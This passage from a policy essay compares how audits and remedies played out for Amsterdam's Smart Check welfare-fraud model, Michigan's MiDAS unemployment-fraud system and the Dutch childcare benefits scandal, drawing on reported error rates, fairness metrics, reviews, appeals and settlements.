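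The city chose a type of model that people can read, limited it to 15 inputs and left out sex, age and nationality. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. In 2022 it tried the model on about a year's worth of applications, and staff re-examined the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for people with and without Dutch citizenship:

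| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show a disadvantage for non-Dutch applicants. The last shows a disadvantage for Dutch applicants, because a flag on one of them was more likely to be a mistake. If one group has more applications that need investigating, a model that makes mistakes generally can't score equally for both groups on all of these measures. The city chose the second row as its definition of fairness because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. It then changed the weight of each past case in the training data until the difference between people with Western and non-Western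 nationalities had almost disappeared.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than others, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at choosing whom to investigate. In late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that the project had cost about 535,000 euros, including a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

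Lighthouse Reports traces the excess of flags to the training data, in which more than half of the cases needed investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A higher threshold could have reduced the excess. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the men and 18.3 per cent of the women, the z-test that auditors use for hiring tools would give about 1.8, just too low to rule out chance. The city could not show whether the model discriminated, and it treated that uncertainty as a reason to stop.

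In the Smart Check case, an audit prevented harm, but the bias tests alone would not have been enough, because the corrected model had passed them. The city also needed a trial on real applications and an official able and willing to act on a bad result. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had called for an end to the project in March 2022, more than a year before the pilot. They argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, an objection that no bias test could have resolved.

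After stopping Smart Check, the city went back to relying on its caseworkers, even though it had found during testing that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. The city's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing cases. The entry does not mention that the pilot contradicted both claims.

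### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan checked its automated fraud detection system only after using it on tens of thousands of people. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the $47 million system, called MiDAS, in October 2013. MiDAS could decide on its own that someone had obtained benefits by fraud. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took the money from people's wages and tax refunds. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records suggesting that a fault in importing data often led MiDAS to accuse people without all the necessary information.

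*Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a 2022 Michigan Supreme Court decision, shows how slowly the agency corrected mistakes. In December 2014 the agency accused Grant Bauserman of fraud and demanded $19,910. He protested on time through the agency's website, but it took his tax refund in June 2015 and did not accept until that September that he had been entitled to his benefits and had misled nobody.

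The unemployment agency had plenty of warnings. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of people waiting for an appeal hearing peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. Judges upheld only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that people appealed. The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015. The state's Auditor General published the 8 per cent figure in an audit the following February, too late to stop the false accusations.

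Stopping MiDAS did not clear the people already accused of fraud. Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, pressed for a review, and the state announced the first results in December 2016. According to the Associated Press (2017), reviewers had examined 22,427 cases decided by computer alone and found 93 per cent of the fraud findings wrong. The state had a financial reason not to look further. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the fund holding penalties and interest had grown from about 3 million dollars in 2011 to about 155 million, and that legislators had just used 10 million of it to help balance the budget.

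The state did go on to review every fraud finding from the period that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
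| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The state promised more than $20.8 million in refunds. In most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat. The high error rates therefore apply to the fraud accusations, which brought the heavy penalties, and not necessarily to the findings of overpayment.

A refund does not make up for months without the money. Bauserman sued in September 2015, and the state argued for years that people like him could not claim damages. Michigan Public (2022) reports that Dana Nessel, the state's attorney general, continued this defence after calling the agency's conduct "egregious" in her election campaign. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages from the state for taking their property without a fair process. Nessel agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, and a judge gave it final approval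 on 29 January 2024.

Relatively few people benefited from the settlement. Because of a deadline for claims, it covered only people whose money the state had first taken on or after 9 March 2015, six months before Bauserman sued. WXYZ's *3,000 Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud* reports that the claimants' lawyers received 9,989 submissions and that 3,206 people qualified for payment, about 8 per cent of the roughly 40,000 people the state had falsely accused. They shared about 5.2 million dollars for their losses, an average of 1,600 dollars each, and another 3 million dollars split equally, about 940 dollars each. Some also received extra money for hardship.

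### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefits in advance and can later demand repayment. It chose which claims to check using a risk model whose inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Under a strict reading of the law, parents who could not document a small part of their childcare costs had to repay the entire benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. Pulitzer Center reports that the authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The demands put families in debt and pushed some into poverty.

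Officials received warnings well before the scandal broke. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the tax authority, advised it to compensate a group of parents. That August the National Ombudsman criticised the authority for stopping the benefits of 232 families and also recommended compensation. The data protection authority concluded in July 2020 that the tax authority had used nationality in unlawful and discriminatory ways. That December a parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed legislators and judges as well as the tax authority and ministers. The government resigned in January 2021.

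By then the government had promised at least 30,000 euros to each parent it recognised as a victim. Compensation is still under way in late 2026, more than nine years after Palmen and the ombudsman recommended payments. Checking the risk model for bias could have reduced discrimination in who came under suspicion. However, the law and the officials who applied it determined how much parents had to repay, so a fair model would have spread the ruinous demands more evenly without making them smaller.

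### Why correcting the model leaves old decisions in place

Once an organisation has acted on a model's output, changing the model does not undo the action. If the lender starts comparing dates of birth in June, later applicants are safer, but the refusal of 14 May still stands. So does every earlier refusal based on a record that the supplier matched by name alone. To repair the harm, the lender has to:

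1. find every decision that the fault could have affected
2. decide each one again using the correct data
3. tell the people concerned, including those who never complained
4. undo what it can, for example by offering the loan or correcting information it passed to others
5. compensate people for what it cannot undo

The first step is much easier if the decision log shows how the supplier matched each record. At the second step, the lender should start by judging the application on the facts as they stood in May. If the applicant has since lost savings because of the refusal, deciding on today's finances alone would penalize the applicant again for the lender's mistake.

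Delay makes correction and repair harder. MiDAS produced 53,633 fraud findings in about 22 months, roughly 2,400 a month. At 15 minutes each, reviewing one month's findings would take 600 hours. Over time, people also move, lose documents or miss the deadline for a claim, as many did in Michigan.

### What separated the four cases

| Case | When the fault came to light | Past decisions | Money for those harmed |
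|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades | With the software on sale | Nobody traced them | No scheme |
| Smart Check | In tests and a pilot | Few to reopen | No scheme |
| MiDAS | During nearly two years of use | The state reviewed 62,784 findings | Refunds, then damages in 2024 |
| Dutch benefits | After years of use | The state reviews them when parents apply | Still under way |

The timing of audits made the greatest difference to how many people needed help. Verma and colleagues warn that audits after launch can delay remedies while harm spreads. The contrast between Smart Check's 1,600 applications and MiDAS's 53,633 accusations supports this warning.

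The auditors' power also differed. Groot Wassink could end Smart Check with an announcement, while Buolamwini and Gebru could not order changes and relied on publicity. Publicity can work well against companies whose customers can buy from a competitor, although it has had little visible effect on employers covered by New York City's hiring law. Unemployed people in Michigan cannot take their claims to another agency, so publicity there had to work through politicians and courts, which took much longer.

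None of these cases shows an organisation promptly reopening its decisions because an audit required it to. Michigan began its review under political pressure, more than a year after it had stopped making automated fraud findings. Paying damages took longer still, because it took almost seven years of litigation to settle whether the state could owe any. A law requiring agencies to reopen affected cases and specifying what they owed could have shortened both delays.

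These four cases can't show how often audits lead to repair. They are well known because somebody exposed the fault and documented what followed, while an audit that a company ignored may leave no trace. Birhane and colleagues consider product recalls, redesigns and bans after AI audits fairly uncommon. The cases also differ in country, law and kind of harm, among other things, so they can't establish which difference mattered most. Only Gender Shades has anything like a comparison group, and nobody had tested that group beforehand.

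### How often people appeal, and how often they win

An organisation that relies on appeals instead of reopening old decisions may leave most of its errors uncorrected. Michigan's figures are unusually good evidence of this, because the state reviewed the cases of people who had not appealed. Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, about 7 per cent of the total. Even if the accused person had won every one, appeals would account for only about one in ten of the findings eventually reversed.

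The few who appealed usually had good reason to. Judges upheld only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that came before them, although the other 92 per cent includes cases they sent back to the agency as well as outright wins. Reviewers in Michigan also reversed 70 per cent of the findings that nobody had appealed, so most of the people who did not appeal had not committed fraud either. The success rate of appeals alone would have been little evidence of this, because people who do not appeal may have weaker cases.

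Many people may never have known they needed to appeal. Teddy Broe, who joined Bauserman's lawsuit, missed the agency's notices because it sent them to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended. The agency took his tax refunds and at first rejected his appeal as too late. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that state auditors told the agency to explain its accusations better. People who did appeal had to wait in the backlog and take time off work for a hearing.

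An appeal also fails if the judges apply the same harsh rule as the officials. Until October 2019, the highest Dutch administrative court accepted the strict reading of the childcare benefits law, so parents could appeal to that court and still have to repay everything.

Human review before a decision helps more people, since they don't have to ask for it. In Michigan, reviewers reversed 44 per cent of the fraud findings that an investigator had handled, compared with 85 per cent of those the computer had made alone. Investigators probably prevented some false accusations, but they still got many cases wrong, and they may have received different kinds of cases, which could explain part of the difference. Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases of their own, and the American hospital staff who could overrule a risk score corrected little of its racial disparity.

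The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026) points out that one person who complains cannot see a pattern across a whole population. The organisation that receives the complaints is able to see such patterns. Michigan's agency was losing most of its fraud appeals while MiDAS was still accusing people, and it could have counted those losses without access to the software's code. A rule could have required the agency to suspend automated findings whenever judges rejected more than half of those appealed, and to reopen the unappealed ones. The early appeals would then have helped protect people who never filed one.
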